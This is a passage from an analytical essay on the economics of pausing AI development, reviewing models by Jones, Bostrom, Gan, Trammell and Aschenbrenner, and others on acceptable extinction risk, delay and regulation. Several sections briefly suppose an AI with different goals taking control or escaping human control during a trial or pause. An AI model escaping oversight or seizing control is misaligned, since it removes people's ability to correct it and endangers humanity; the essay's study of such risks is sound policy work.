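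The answer depends on how quickly additional income loses its value. Jones starts from a standard American figure of $10 million per life, which makes a year of life worth about six times what the average person consumes in a year. If the annual risk of extinction is 1 percent and every doubling of income adds the same amount of satisfaction, society should use the AI for 40 years, become 55 times as rich and accept a one in three chance of extinction. If each doubling adds only half as much as the one before, society should stop after four and a half years, when people are 57 percent richer and the total risk has reached 4 percent. If the annual risk is 2 percent, society should not use the AI at all on either assumption about income. Jones says he made these risks up, and the example is useful mainly because it shows how much the answer depends on them.

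In his fuller model, all the risk comes at launch. Without AI, incomes grow by 2 percent a year and 1 percent of people die each year. The table gives the highest risk society should accept for different benefits. "Limitless wealth" means consumption immediately becomes infinite.

| What AI brings | Each doubling of income adds almost as much as the last | Adds half as much | Adds a quarter as much |
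|---|---|---|---|
| 10% growth | 35% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| Limitless wealth | 93% | 7.1% | 2.6% |
| 10% growth and half the death rate | 57% | 29% | 26.5% |
| Limitless wealth and half the death rate | 95% | 30% | 27% |
| Limitless wealth, less discounting | 91% | 3.1% | 0.9% |
| Limitless wealth and half the death rate, less discounting | 99% | 91% | 91% |

In the two right-hand columns, satisfaction has an upper limit, so even infinite wealth is worth only a small risk. Longer lives justify a much larger one. Jones adds the death rate to the discount rate and subtracts the birth rate, since a larger population makes later years matter more. Halving the death rate lowers this combined rate from 2 percent a year to 1.5, which makes the future worth a third more and is enough by itself to justify a 25 percent risk.

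Less discounting makes society more cautious about gambling for wealth but far less cautious about gambling for longer lives. In Jones's example, the combined rate is 0.55 percent without AI and 0.05 percent with it, so the future with AI is worth 11 times as much, and a risk of about 91 percent is acceptable. Giving up pure time preference, even to protect future generations, can therefore support such a gamble. The acceptable risk is this high because the example assumes that the birth rate stays the same while deaths fall, so the population grows faster forever. In a simpler example with a fixed number of births each year, Jones finds that doubling everyone's lifespan would justify a risk of up to 50 percent.

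All these limits apply to a choice between launching now and never launching. Jones notes that it might be better to wait until AI is safer, but he does not model the wait, which would sacrifice little under his own assumptions. In the middle column, with limitless wealth and half the death rate, society should accept a risk of up to 30 percent. If the risk is 10 percent, launching is much better than giving up AI. Yet a one-year delay would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk by as little as about half a percentage point, because people in the model already enjoy six sevenths of the greatest possible satisfaction while they wait.

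Growiec and Prettner (2026) reach a more cautious conclusion in *The Economics of p(doom)*. In their best scenario, an AI that shares human goals runs a fully automated economy, and output grows about as fast as computing power, which has historically grown 20 to 30 percent a year. In others, an AI with different goals takes control and humanity dies out, either at once or later. They find that a planner acting for humanity would pay a great deal to reduce even a small risk, and might prefer never to build such an AI if the risk could not be eliminated. The result changes only if satisfaction can rise without limit as people grow richer. Their conclusion is convincing for an AI that brings mainly wealth. For one that doubled human lifespans, Jones's figures suggest a planner should accept a good deal more risk.

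Societies can also pay for safety directly. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, starts from the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4 percent of a year's output in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent. At $10 million per life, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's output per head.

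In Jones's main case, AI carries a 1 percent risk of extinction over ten years. Spending could remove at most half of that risk, and spending a full year's national output would remove a quarter of it. Even though people in this case discount at 1 percent a year and give no weight to future generations, the best policy is to spend 15.8 percent of output every year for the decade. When Jones varies the assumptions at random, the best share still averages above 8 percent. The analysis is weakest on how effective the spending would be, which Jones has to guess. If spending does little to reduce the risk, or if the risk is very low, the best amount can be zero.

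The same value of life can be used to convert a delay in prosperity into an equivalent risk of death. If each doubling of income adds half as much satisfaction as the one before, a year of limitless wealth is worth at most one more year of present consumption, or about $56,000 for the average American. That person would pay the same amount to avoid a 0.56 percent risk of death. On this assumption, wealth alone adds at most about half a percentage point to the break-even figure for each year of delay. The figure would be higher for poorer people.

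### Whether impatience should count

Many philosophers think pure time preference is a mistake, at least when it affects other people. The philosopher and economist Frank Ramsey called it "ethically indefensible" in 1928. The argument is that a person's pain is equally bad whenever it happens, just as it is equally bad wherever it happens. A pure time preference of 3 percent a year implies that a government should let 2.5 million people die in 2526 to prevent one death today, and hardly anyone would defend that choice.

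The objection is weaker when people discount their own lives. Someone who prefers a good year now to a slightly better one at 80 may be unwise, but wrongs nobody else. Bostrom's models for people alive today use discounting in this sense. Applying the same 3 percent rate to people who have not been born is harder to justify, because they have no say in how impatient the living are.

Economists who defend pure time preference point out that people show it whenever they borrow at high interest to buy something sooner. They argue that a democratic government that ignored this would be replacing its citizens' values with a philosopher's. Another argument is that if later generations counted fully, and a dollar invested today could benefit all of them, the living might have to give up most of their income. And if the future has no end, its total value may be infinite under every policy, which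 would make policies impossible to compare. When Jones lowers his discount rate, he stops just above zero to keep the totals finite.

Later generations will probably be richer, so additional money will do less for them. This weakens the argument from saving and is a good enough reason not to impoverish the present for their sake, but it is no reason to care less about whether they exist. Infinite totals are a real problem, but discounting for a small annual chance of extinction solves it without treating anyone's life as less important. The British economist Nicholas Stern's 2006 review of climate change does this by discounting well-being by 0.1 percent a year. At that rate, a one-year delay in the face of a 10 percent risk is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by more than 0.09 percentage points, and a smaller reduction may be enough.

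The strongest practical point in the economists' favour is that voters will not accept unlimited sacrifices for the distant future. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, agree that democratic governments cannot base policy on an argument that demands such sacrifices, but they argue that governments do not need to, because ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports spending much more on preventing catastrophes.

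How much the dispute matters for a pause depends on how much the pause would reduce the risk. A one-year delay that lowered the risk from 10 percent to 5 percent would be worthwhile at any discount rate up to about 5.4 percent, even if life before AI counted for nothing. On the same assumption, a one-year delay that lowered it from 10 percent to 9.9 percent would be worthwhile only at a rate below about 0.11 percent, which leaves almost no room for pure time preference.

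## Dangers that continue during a delay

A nuclear war or an engineered plague that ended civilisation during a pause would be as permanent a loss as a failed AI launch. The calculations so far have mostly counted the deaths of people who grow old during a pause and left out this risk to humanity as a whole. Nuclear arsenals, laboratories that can alter viruses and the AI systems already in use would remain while companies stopped building stronger AI. Bostrom lists these dangers among the drawbacks of a pause, because a more advanced AI might have helped to contain them.

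### State risk and step risk

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom distinguished two kinds of risk. State risk builds up with time spent in a condition. For example, each year that countries keep nuclear weapons brings some chance of nuclear war, and two years bring about twice as much. Step risk comes from moving to a new technology. The first launch of a superintelligence might kill everyone, but waiting ten years to launch it does not make the launch ten times as dangerous.

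One technology can pose both step risks and state risks. A company takes a step risk when it trains a model stronger than any before it, and a state risk each month it keeps the model running.

A delay adds state risk. It lowers step risk only if people use the time to make the step safer. If the hazard rate from everything except the launch is *h* a year, humanity survives a delay of *D* years with probability e^(−*hD*). Let *q* and *p* again be the launch risks now and after the delay, and suppose that a successful AI would end the other dangers. Waiting then gives humanity a better chance of survival when

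(1 − *p*)e^(−*hD*) > 1 − *q*.

On the impersonal view, these continuing dangers greatly increase how much a delay must lower the risk from AI to be worthwhile. If the only loss were five years out of a billion-year future, a five-year delay would have to lower the risk by just 0.0000005 percentage points. With a background hazard of 0.1 percent a year, it must lower a 10 percent risk by almost half a percentage point, about a million times as much.

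### Weighing a safer launch against the wait

Bostrom credits a 2021 model by Binder with a very simple rule for choosing the launch date. Humanity reaches a safe future only if it survives until the launch and the launch then succeeds, so its overall chance is the product of those two probabilities. Another year of waiting lowers the chance of surviving until the launch by a proportion *h*, the background hazard, and raises the chance of a successful launch by some other proportion. Waiting helps as long as that second proportion is larger than *h*, and the best time to launch is when the two are equal.

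If safety research lowers the launch risk *p* at a rate *r*, the chance of success, 1 − *p*, rises by *rp* a year, which in proportion is *rp*/(1 − *p*). People should therefore wait while *rp*/(1 − *p*) is greater than *h*, or equivalently while

*p* > *h*/(*h* + *r*).

Bostrom's rule for people alive today has the same form, with a person's death rate in place of humanity's.

Suppose that the launch risk is 10 percent and falls by a tenth each year, so that *r* is about 0.105. With a background hazard of 0.1 percent a year, the threshold is 0.001/0.106, or about 0.9 percent, and the risk takes about 22 years to fall that far. Waiting that long raises humanity's chance of reaching a safe future from 90 to 97 percent. With a background hazard of 1 percent a year, the threshold is 8.7 percent, and the best wait is about 1.4 years, which raises that chance by only a tenth of a percentage point.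 If people waited 22 years believing the hazard was 0.1 percent when it was really 1 percent, the chance would fall to 79 percent.

| Background hazard | Launch once risk falls to | Best wait if risk starts at 10% | Five-year delay must lower a 10% risk by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 870,000 a year | 0.001% | 87 years | 0.0005 points |
| 0.01% a year | 0.09% | 44 years | 0.045 points |
| 0.1% a year | 0.9% | 22 years | 0.45 points |
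| 1% a year | 8.7% | 1.4 years | 4.6 points |

The first row covers natural dangers such as asteroids and supervolcanoes. Its hazard is an upper limit cited in *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024), based on how long humans and other mammals have survived. If nature were the only threat, people could wait for generations, assuming safety research kept succeeding at the same pace throughout.

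No comparable record exists for dangers that people have created. Other economists often cite Stern's figure of 0.1 percent, but nobody measured it. Estimates for a whole century can also mislead, because they usually include AI itself and weapons not yet invented. Someone who puts the total risk this century at 20 percent might put the risk from nuclear weapons and other existing dangers at 1 percent a century, which is the second row of the table.

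Dangers are a reason to hurry only if a successful launch would remove them. If AI cut a background hazard of 1 percent a year to half a percent, the best wait would grow from 1.4 years to about eight. Treaties and vaccines can also lower the background hazard. If only AI could ever do so, refusing to launch would make extinction certain in the end, and even a very dangerous launch would eventually be better than none.

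Governments may judge the danger of delay by the threat to their own survival rather than humanity's. A government that sees a 1 percent chance each year of being destroyed in a war would launch AI once the risk of launching fell to 8.7 percent, though humanity as a whole might do better to wait until it fell to 0.9 percent. A breakthrough in AI safety would mostly lead that government to launch sooner, at about the same risk.

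For people alive today, the risk of extinction during a delay adds to the ordinary risk of dying. In Bostrom's basic model, the best wait is about 11 years at the actual death rate of about 0.75 percent a year, if the launch risk starts at 20 percent and falls by a tenth each year. A yearly extinction risk of 0.1 percent during the wait shortens it to about ten years, and a risk of 1 percent shortens it to less than four. Smaller disasters also add to the risk of dying. For example, a 1 percent yearly chance of a war that kills a tenth of humanity raises the average person's yearly risk by 0.1 percentage points.

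### Whether faster progress is safer

New technology created most of these dangers, but Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) argue against slowing all of it down to reduce them. In the latest version of their paper, they find that the rate of technological growth that minimises the total risk of catastrophe is usually above zero and "may easily be high".

Their argument begins with state risk. Suppose that the hazard rate *δ* depends only on the level of technology, *A*. If technology advances at speed *v*, the world spends 1/*v* years on each unit of progress, and the total hazard is

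∫ *δ*(*A*)/*v*(*A*) d*A*.

Doubling the speed at which humanity passes through each level halves the cumulative hazard from that level. If a dangerous period lasts 50 years and the chance of catastrophe is 0.2 percent a year, the total chance is 9.5 percent. Shortening the period to 25 years lowers the total to 4.9 percent.

Faster progress can therefore make next year more dangerous and still improve the odds of long-term survival. Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out in slides from January 2025 that concern for the short term can be a reason to slow technology down. Someone who mainly wants the next 20 years to go well might put off the most dangerous period, while someone who wants humanity to last a million years would want to get through it quickly. This reverses the usual positions in the AI debate, where people who care most about the distant future tend to favour waiting.

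The argument assumes that the dangerous period ends. If technology never makes the world much safer, a catastrophe will happen eventually whether progress is fast or slow. Stopping progress forever would not prevent one either. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a shock that returns the world to 1924. The hazard might fall at first, but people would live through the nuclear standoffs of the twentieth century again, and after enough repetitions one of them would presumably end in catastrophe.

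Rising wealth is a reason to expect the danger to pass. As people grow richer, further consumption adds less to their lives and they have more to lose by dying, so they become willing to give up more for safety. In the model, a planner at first allows every risky technology and later restricts them more and more. The hazard rises and then falls, a pattern economists call a Kuznets curve. The hazard falls fast enough to give humanity a chance of lasting indefinitely only if each doubling of consumption adds less satisfaction than the one before.

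Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which the economy grows 2 percent a year and the hazard, the chance that humanity destroys itself in a given year, is now 0.1 percent. In their example, the hazard starts to fall in about 25 years, and humanity has roughly a 65 percent chance of never destroying itself. Moving all technology forward by ten years raises that chance by about 0.7 percentage points. By the same arithmetic, a ten-year standstill at today's hazard would lower it by about the same amount. Both effects are small compared with the ten percentage points of risk that some supporters of a pause hope to remove.

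Although Thorstad doubts that the danger will pass, he thought an early version of this model was the best argument that it would. But he objected that the model treated consumption as the source of the danger, when new technology seems to cause the most worrying risks (Harris summarises the exchange). The later versions address this objection by letting technology itself raise the hazard.

Their assumption of a planner is harder to accept. Governments compete, and a rich country that fears its neighbour may spend its wealth on deadlier weapons. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that bad policy could weaken or overturn their result. They also cite an estimate that the world spent only about $100 million in 2020 specifically on reducing existential risk. They think the true total is much higher, because many regulations and health programmes reduce such risks without stating that as their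 aim, but this spending is hardly evidence of a planner.

### When speed adds to the danger

Step risk weakens the case for speed. If each new technology carries the same risk however fast it arrives, developing ten in one year carries as much step risk as developing them over ten years. Faster progress is then safer only because it shortens exposure to state risk.

But rushing may make each step more dangerous, since engineers have less time to test one system before they build the next. Trammell and Aschenbrenner let the yearly step risk grow with *v*^*ζ*, where *v* is again the speed of progress. A given advance takes less time at a higher speed, so its total risk grows with *v*^(*ζ* − 1). If *ζ* is 2, doubling the speed quadruples the yearly step risk and halves the number of years, which doubles the total.

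An invented example shows how this produces a safest speed. Suppose an advance in AI carries a step risk of ten percentage points if developers complete it in one year, five points if they take two years, and one point if they take ten. The background hazard adds 0.1 points each year. The total risk is 10.1 points for one year, 2 for ten years and about 3.3 for 30 years, and ten years is the safest choice. If the background hazard were ten times as high, the safest choice would be a little over three years.

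Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept this limit in the latest version of their paper. In a passage that the business newsletter 2PM quotes in *Strategy* (2026), they write that step risk of this kind can make the safest growth rate finite, though it stays above zero as long as there is any state risk. That rate may still be far below the present one, so 2PM misreads the paper when it concludes that a pause merely lengthens humanity's exposure to danger. The theorem about stagnation also assumes that the stagnation is permanent. At a background hazard of 0.1 percent a year, a five-year pause adds about half a percentage point of risk.

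Faster development can be safer under good policy even when *ζ* is above 1, because the added risk gives the planner a reason to impose stricter rules. With the values in the authors' illustration, a brief acceleration lowers the total risk for any *ζ* below 5 if the planner has already begun to restrict risky technologies. The authors warn that their formula exaggerates this effect because it assumes that one safety measure protects against any number of experiments at once, as testing sewage for new viruses might. Protective equipment doesn't fit this assumption, since every laboratory needs its own.

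### Slowing AI while other technology advances

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's main result for a world without policy applies when all technology speeds up or slows down together. They give a counterexample in which only the risky technology speeds up. The hazard in year *t* is *A*/(1 + *t*)², where *A* is the level of the risky technology and the denominator represents protective tools and policies that improve on their own schedule. If *A* grows with the square root of time, the total hazard over all years is 2, and humanity has about a 14 percent chance of surviving forever. If *A* grows faster, with time to the power 1.5, the total hazard is infinite and catastrophe is certain.

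A slowdown that affects only AI is like the slower case in this example if safety research, vaccine development and diplomacy continue. That would be an instance of what Ord calls differential progress.

A pause could also increase some dangers. Suppose tools for engineering viruses kept getting cheaper during the pause, and only advanced AI could have designed defences quickly enough. The pause would then delay those defences while the danger grew. How much protection it would delay depends on whether the rules allow narrow AI systems for medicine and biological defence, which a ban on training more powerful general systems need not prohibit. The result that faster growth is safer cannot settle this, because it has little bearing on changes in the order in which technologies arrive.

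### A ceiling on monthly risk

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) applies the distinction between state and step risk to AI itself. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models the period between AI that can fully automate software engineering and AI that surpasses top human experts at nearly every mental task. In the model, catastrophe means an irreversible loss of human control.

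An AI company divides its computing power among customers, research into stronger models, and safety research. The hazard rate each month is

[*h*(*F*) + *k*(*F*) × *v*] × e^(−*S*),

where *F* is the capability of the best model and *v* the speed at which it is rising. The first term in brackets is the state risk of running the present model, and the second is the step risk of advancing to a stronger one. *S* is the stock of safety knowledge, which protects against both. Slowing down without learning anything leaves the total step risk unchanged and adds months of state risk, so it makes matters worse. A slowdown helps only through *S*.

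Gan asks whether a regulator can promise both to cap the hazard and to limit the delay. In the main scenario, the cap is 0.0492 a month for the whole industry, or about 1.6 percent for each of three companies. The AI Futures Project suggests 1 percent per company. The limit on delay means that no level of capability may arrive more than 12 months later than it would at full speed, which is roughly the time a rival would need to catch up.

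The whole period lasts 18 months at full speed, so the extra year gives the company 30 months. Without any safety knowledge, running the final model would carry a hazard 57 times the ceiling. Research must halve the hazard almost six times to bring it down to the ceiling. If the company devotes all its computing power to safety, each halving takes 2.9 months and the whole task takes at least 17 months. If safety research is less than 57 percent as productive as Gan assumes, the task takes more than 30 months, and the company cannot keep both promises under any policy.

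One policy that can keep them when safety research is 69 percent as productive as assumed starts with a year of safety research alone. The company then develops its models on the original schedule, 12 months late. Computing power has quadrupled by then, so an eighth of it can do the work that would have taken half of it a year earlier, and the rest goes to more safety research. The chance of catastrophe is 8 percent, compared with 75 percent at full speed. The 75 percent figure assumes more productive safety research, so the comparison slightly favours full speed. Customers receive no service for 30 months and lose 13 percent of the value they would otherwise have received over five years.

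Waiting adds little risk in this scenario because it happens early, while the models are still fairly harmless. In the calculation that Gan uses to set the productivity of safety research, a 12-month pause at the start adds less than two percentage points of risk from running the existing model, and the knowledge gained removes almost two thirds of all later hazard. Near the end of a full-speed race, the state risk alone reaches a hazard of 0.6 a month, so running such a model for one month would carry about a 45 percent chance of disaster. Bostrom's advice to build the system quickly and pause before deployment therefore depends on developers being able to study a finished system without letting it escape. His multiphase model includes no risk from the system itself during the pause.

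Almost all of Gan's inputs are judgments. The AI Futures Project supplied the 18 months, the 75 percent risk, the year a rival would need, and an estimate that government limits on risk could cut that risk to 40 percent. Gan treats those limits as equivalent to a year's pause and infers from this that a month of ordinary safety research removes 8.3 percent of all later hazard, a figure nobody has measured. Gan also chose the even split between state and step risk and the rate at which extra spending on safety loses its effect. Some data support the assumption that computing power doubles every six months, because the amount used to train AI models has grown at about that pace since the early 2010s.

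Many people would start from a much lower risk than 75 percent, and surveys of AI researchers that Gan cites report medians of 5 to 10 percent. If the risk at full speed were 10 percent and every hazard shrank in proportion, learning first would reduce it to about 0.6 percent. A year's delay would then lower the risk by more than nine percentage points, well above the 0.75 points needed to make up for the deaths during that year. The case for the policy therefore holds even under a far more optimistic view of AI. It would be weakened more if safety research achieved little, or if companies or rivals ignored the rules, which the model leaves out.

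### If death rates change before the launch

Gan's catastrophe kills or disempowers everyone together, but Bostrom also considers how AI that falls short of superintelligence could raise or lower the number of people who die each year. Such systems might help people make new biological weapons, control swarms of armed drones or destabilise politics enough to start a major war. They might also lead to new treatments, but these would take longer to have an effect, so he thinks a sudden change in death rates around the time such systems appear is more likely to be a rise. This is a reason to keep the final pause short.

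When Bostrom doubles the death rate during the pause, from one in 40 a year to one in 20, the best pause becomes only modestly shorter. Doubling the actual rate, from 0.75 percent to 1.5, also makes little difference under the simple rule without discounting. In his scenario with a burst of safety progress at the start of the pause, the best pause stays at 16 months if the launch risk starts at 20 percent, and shrinks from a little over six years to about five if it starts at 50 percent. A much larger rise in deaths would shorten the best pause more.

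Bostrom also considers a case where the death rate falls to one in 1,400, the level he expects superintelligence to achieve. In the basic model without discounting, people would then do best to keep waiting as long as research made the launch safer. With a 3 percent discount rate and a better life after the launch, the best pause grows, but not dramatically, because impatient people still want the better life soon. At 1.5 percent, it grows much more, especially when the launch risk starts very high.

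These results cover only ordinary deaths. A background hazard of 0.1 percent a year is small compared with today's death rate, but it is higher than one in 1,400. If medicine had conquered ageing without superintelligence, war and engineered plagues could be the greatest threats to the average person's life. In the basic model, with safety research still lowering the launch risk by a tenth each year, that hazard would justify launching once that risk had fallen to about 1 percent.

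## What can be learned by waiting

In the models so far, a delay is worthwhile only if safety research makes AI less dangerous. Waiting can also help by giving people time to learn how dangerous AI already is. A company that learned during a pause that its system was deadly could decide not to launch it, even if nobody knew how to fix it yet.

Arrow and Fisher (1974) studied this benefit in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*. Suppose a developer wants to build on a wilderness, and nobody knows how much people will value it in 20 years. People can still build later if they wait, but they cannot bring the wilderness back if they build now and regret it. In *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, Henry (1974) considered a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forest. He showed that planners who replace uncertain future benefits with their averages will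 choose irreversible projects too often, even if they are indifferent to risk.

Such planners leave out option value, the extra worth of a choice that keeps other choices open until more is known. The OECD uses the narrower term quasi-option value for the value of the information people gain by putting off a commitment. It exists only if the commitment is irreversible, its outcome is uncertain and people can learn something while they wait.

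Suppose there is a 90 percent chance that an AI is safe, in which case launching it is worth 100, and a 10 percent chance that it is deadly, in which case launching it loses 400. Never launching is worth zero. An immediate launch is then worth

0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 400 = 50.

Waiting a year reduces the value of every outcome by 5 percent. If people learn during that year whether the system is safe, they launch only a safe one, and waiting is worth 0.95 × 90 = 85.5. If they learn nothing, they launch anyway, and waiting is worth 0.95 × 50 = 47.5. The whole gain comes from the information, since delay alone loses 2.5 compared with launching immediately.

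An immediate launch is much harder to justify when waiting would teach people something. If waiting teaches nothing, people should launch now as long as the chance of a deadly system is below 20 percent, but if a year's wait would reveal whether the system is deadly, that threshold falls to about 1.2 percent. Launching now is easier to justify when people can undo a mistake. If they could shut down a dangerous system after losing 20 instead of 400, launching now would be worth 88, slightly more than waiting for perfect information.

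A test that never rejected a safe system would justify the year's wait even if it caught only one deadly system in 15. But false alarms quickly reduce the value of waiting. If the test caught half of all deadly systems and wrongly rejected a fifth of the safe ones, waiting would be worth 49.4, a little less than launching now.

The rule is less reliable when people choose how far to go as well as whether to act. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, found that in an all-or-nothing choice, option value can never exceed the value of the information, but some of his conclusions change when many levels of development are possible. According to *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*, the case for holding back applies more widely than economists had recognised, but it can fail if people are very unwilling to accept less now in return for more later.

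### When waiting is irreversible too

Deaths during a delay are permanent. At the present death rate, a 5 percent loss corresponds to the deaths that occur in a little under seven years. But the example already counts that loss as part of the harm of waiting, and calling it irreversible does not make it larger. If waiting would lose more than 44 percent of the value, people should launch at once, even if they would learn everything by waiting.

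In *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that when a harm is irreversible and regulators know little about its size or likelihood, they should pay to keep the option of preventing it later. He also points out that both acting and waiting often involve irreversible losses. Greenhouse gases stay in the air for centuries, but a country that replaces its power stations cannot get the money back if the danger turns out to be small. In later work he separates option value from another reason for caution, which is that some things, such as a species, have no substitute once lost. This reason applies even if people would learn nothing by waiting.

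Both sides of the AI debate can appeal to Sunstein's reasons, since neither a parent who dies during a delay nor humanity can be replaced. The choice still has to depend on the size and probability of each loss, and on what people could do afterwards. The survivors of a harmful delay can use what they have learned to choose better, but extinction would leave no one to do so.

For people alive today, learning that an AI is deadly may be of little value unless someone can repair it. Suppose that a launch carries a 10 percent risk, and that people live another 1,400 years on average if it succeeds and 40 if it never happens, as Bostrom assumes. An immediate launch gives them 1,260 years on average. Waiting a year for a perfect test gives them about 1,255 if they must abandon a system that fails, because deaths during that year take away more years of life than the test saves. If researchers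 could repair a failed system within ten years, the same test would raise the average to about 1,380 years.

The result depends on the gain in lifespan being enormous. If AI gave people 60 years instead of 40, the test would be worth a year's wait even without a repair. The worked example also favours waiting more strongly because it treats a disaster as four times as bad as a success is good. People who give weight to future generations have a reason to choose a ratio like that.

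### Adopting AI gradually

A society can also use AI in some sectors while it waits for evidence about others. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy in which each sector can keep its old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to cause a disaster, such as disinformation that damages democracy or cyberattacks that halt production. Some sectors would then be unable to switch back, and the damage would be greater if the technology had become more capable.

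People in this model learn just by watching time pass. Let *μ* be the probability that a disaster is coming and *λ* the yearly rate at which it would strike if it were. As long as nothing happens, the probability changes at the rate

−*λμ*(1 − *μ*).

In the paper's example, *μ* starts at 20 percent, and a disaster would take an average of 20 years to strike. After 20 years without one, *μ* has fallen to about 8 percent, and after 40 years to about 3 percent.

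A sector should switch once the extra output outweighs the expected loss from being stuck with a harmful technology. The least dangerous sectors therefore go first, and the rest follow at an increasing pace as confidence grows. If the old technology improves by 2 percent a year, full adoption of the new one should take about 40 years if it improves by 2.6 percent a year and almost 60 if it improves by 3.8 percent.

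Faster improvement in a technology can be a reason to adopt it more slowly. It makes a later disaster more harmful, and it makes a short delay matter less because most of the technology's value lies further in the future. In sectors where the damage would be smaller than the output, faster improvement is instead a reason to adopt sooner. With the paper's numbers, faster improvement means that the safest sector should switch after about nine years instead of 18, while the most dangerous sectors should wait longer.

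In the model, private companies adopt the technology too quickly because they bear only part of the damage it does. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest taxing each sector according to the harm its use of the technology could do to others, or banning the technology from the most dangerous sectors until it has a better record. This would allow AI in hospitals while keeping it out of power grids, if the evidence showed that it was safer in hospitals.

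The model's timetable is a poor guide to how long patients should wait. The household in the model never dies, so a 40-year delay means lost output but no deaths. The authors chose their numbers for illustration and urge caution in interpreting the results. They also assume that people learn equally fast however little they use the technology.

### When people learn only from use

The economist Gans (2024) questions that last assumption in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*. He distinguishes learning in a laboratory from learning by using AI in the real world. Laboratory tests work well when their conditions resemble ordinary use, as in many trials of drugs and building materials, but less well when the harm depends on how millions of people react. For example, a new social media algorithm may look harmless in a short trial but change people's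 behaviour once everybody uses it.

Gans's model has two periods. In the first, people choose the share of possible uses in which to adopt AI, and if AI is harmful, their chance of discovering it equals that share. Suppose that full use gains 100 in each period if AI is safe and loses 400 if it is harmful, and that the second period counts 95 percent as much as the first. Without learning, people should adopt AI only if the chance of harm is below 20 percent. If they learn from use and can withdraw AI afterwards, they should adopt it everywhere if the chance is below about 33 percent. Between 20 and about 33 percent, they accept an average loss in the first period because they learn whether to continue.

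If people cannot withdraw AI once they have adopted it, the best choice is often a partial trial. With a 15 percent chance of harm, they should start with about 72 percent of uses, although they would have adopted AI everywhere if they could learn nothing more. At 21 percent, they should still start with about 47 percent of uses, even though without learning they would have adopted it nowhere. Above about 23 percent, they should not start at all.

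The table gives Gans's general results for how the chance to learn changes adoption in the first period.

| How people learn | If they can withdraw AI | If they cannot withdraw AI |
|---|---|---|
| From use | Adopt more | Adopt less if AI already looked worthwhile; otherwise they may adopt more |
| In a laboratory | No change | Adopt less if AI already looked worthwhile; otherwise no change |

Economic Policy's summary of Gans's work, *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, says the precautionary argument "is turned on its head" when people can learn only from real use. This is right for harms that people can survive and correct, such as students learning less because a chatbot writes their essays. It does not apply to extinction, which would leave no one to learn from the mistake or correct it. Gans is mainly concerned with ordinary harms such as lost jobs, misinformation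 and cyberattacks.

He also suggests ways to make mistakes easier to reverse. Governments could fund several different designs for AI, so that people could switch to another if the dominant one proved harmful. The nuclear industry shows the danger of neglecting this, since early military needs helped lock it into reactor designs that were not the safest or most efficient.

In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) propose that a regulator decide whether a developer may release a system at once or must first test it on a limited scale outside the laboratory. The regulator would then use the evidence from any such test to approve the system or withdraw it. This suits harms that show up among a few users, but a system that could escape human control might do so during a small trial.

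### A speed limit that follows the evidence

In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) model a company and a regulator that learn both as a technology advances and as time passes. The company chooses how far to develop or deploy the technology at each date, and it can never go back to a lower level. The two kinds of evidence can depend on each other. For example, a side effect might become visible only after many people have used a powerful system for several years, so neither a long pause at a low level nor a rapid expansion would have revealed it.

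The regulator sets a cap on the technology's level at each date and changes later caps as evidence arrives. Suppose it lets a company double the power of its AI systems this year. The company will probably go to the cap if its private tests go well, but may stop earlier if they go badly. In the model, the company is always at least as eager to advance as society is, because it gets more of the benefits or suffers less of the harm, so when the company wants to stop, society should too.

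The cap therefore guarantees that, whatever the company privately learns, society can expect to do at least as well as if the regulator controlled the technology directly and used only its own information. No other system of caps, taxes or subsidies in the model can guarantee more. Koh and Sanguanmoo also prove that, if the technology has a finite number of levels, their cap is the only policy that both offers this guarantee and never gives the regulator a reason to replace it later.

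The guarantee covers only the average outcome given what the regulator knows, so a regulator with poor information may still set the cap too high and allow a disaster, or too low and hold back a good technology for years. The proof assumes that the technology is either good or bad, that the company knows at least as much as the regulator, and that the regulator can enforce the cap. The model has only one company, so no competitor can overtake it while it waits. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limits should be and who should set them.

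Their earlier paper, *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), explains why a tax might not be enough. When harms are rare and extreme, each month without a disaster makes a company a little more confident. It may stay just confident enough to continue, even though a regulator with the same beliefs would stop. Koh and Sanguanmoo call this weak optimism and show that, under a tax on research, it can lead to losses of any size. A firm cap prevents this because the company must stop at the cap however confident it is.

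### Letting tests decide the launch date

Bostrom adds safety tests to his model of a pause between building a superintelligence and launching it. When the pause begins, the system's risk of killing everyone is unknown. It could be 1, 5, 20, 50, 80, 95 or 99 percent, each equally likely. Safety research then lowers the risk, and developers run a new test each time it has fallen by another fifth. A system with a 30 percent risk when tested has a 30 percent chance of failing the test.

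The average risk is 50 percent at the start and 40 percent by the time of the first test. If the system passes, the estimate falls to about 24 percent, and if it fails, the estimate rises to about 64 percent. The best plan is therefore a rule for deciding after each result whether to launch or keep working. A fixed launch date would make developers wait too long with a safe system or launch a dangerous one too soon.

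In most of Bostrom's scenarios, the best rule leads to a short delay on average. Developers usually launch within a year or two if the system was fairly safe to begin with, and wait longer if it keeps failing tests. Compared with the best fixed pause, testing sometimes allows an earlier launch and sometimes a safer one. The average benefit is small in percentage terms, partly because the tests are infrequent and crude. In his scenario with a burst of safety progress at the start of the pause, only two tests take place in the first 16 months, and the next ones are more than four years apart.

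Bostrom's tests are good at identifying terrible systems but poor at distinguishing a 10 percent risk from a 20 percent risk. A system whose risk stayed at 10 percent would pass ten tests in a row about 35 percent of the time, and one whose risk stayed at 20 percent would do so about 11 percent of the time. After ten passes, someone who had started out thinking the two risks equally likely would still give the higher one a probability of nearly one in four. Yet a difference of ten percentage points is enough to justify more than a decade of delay if every death counts equally.

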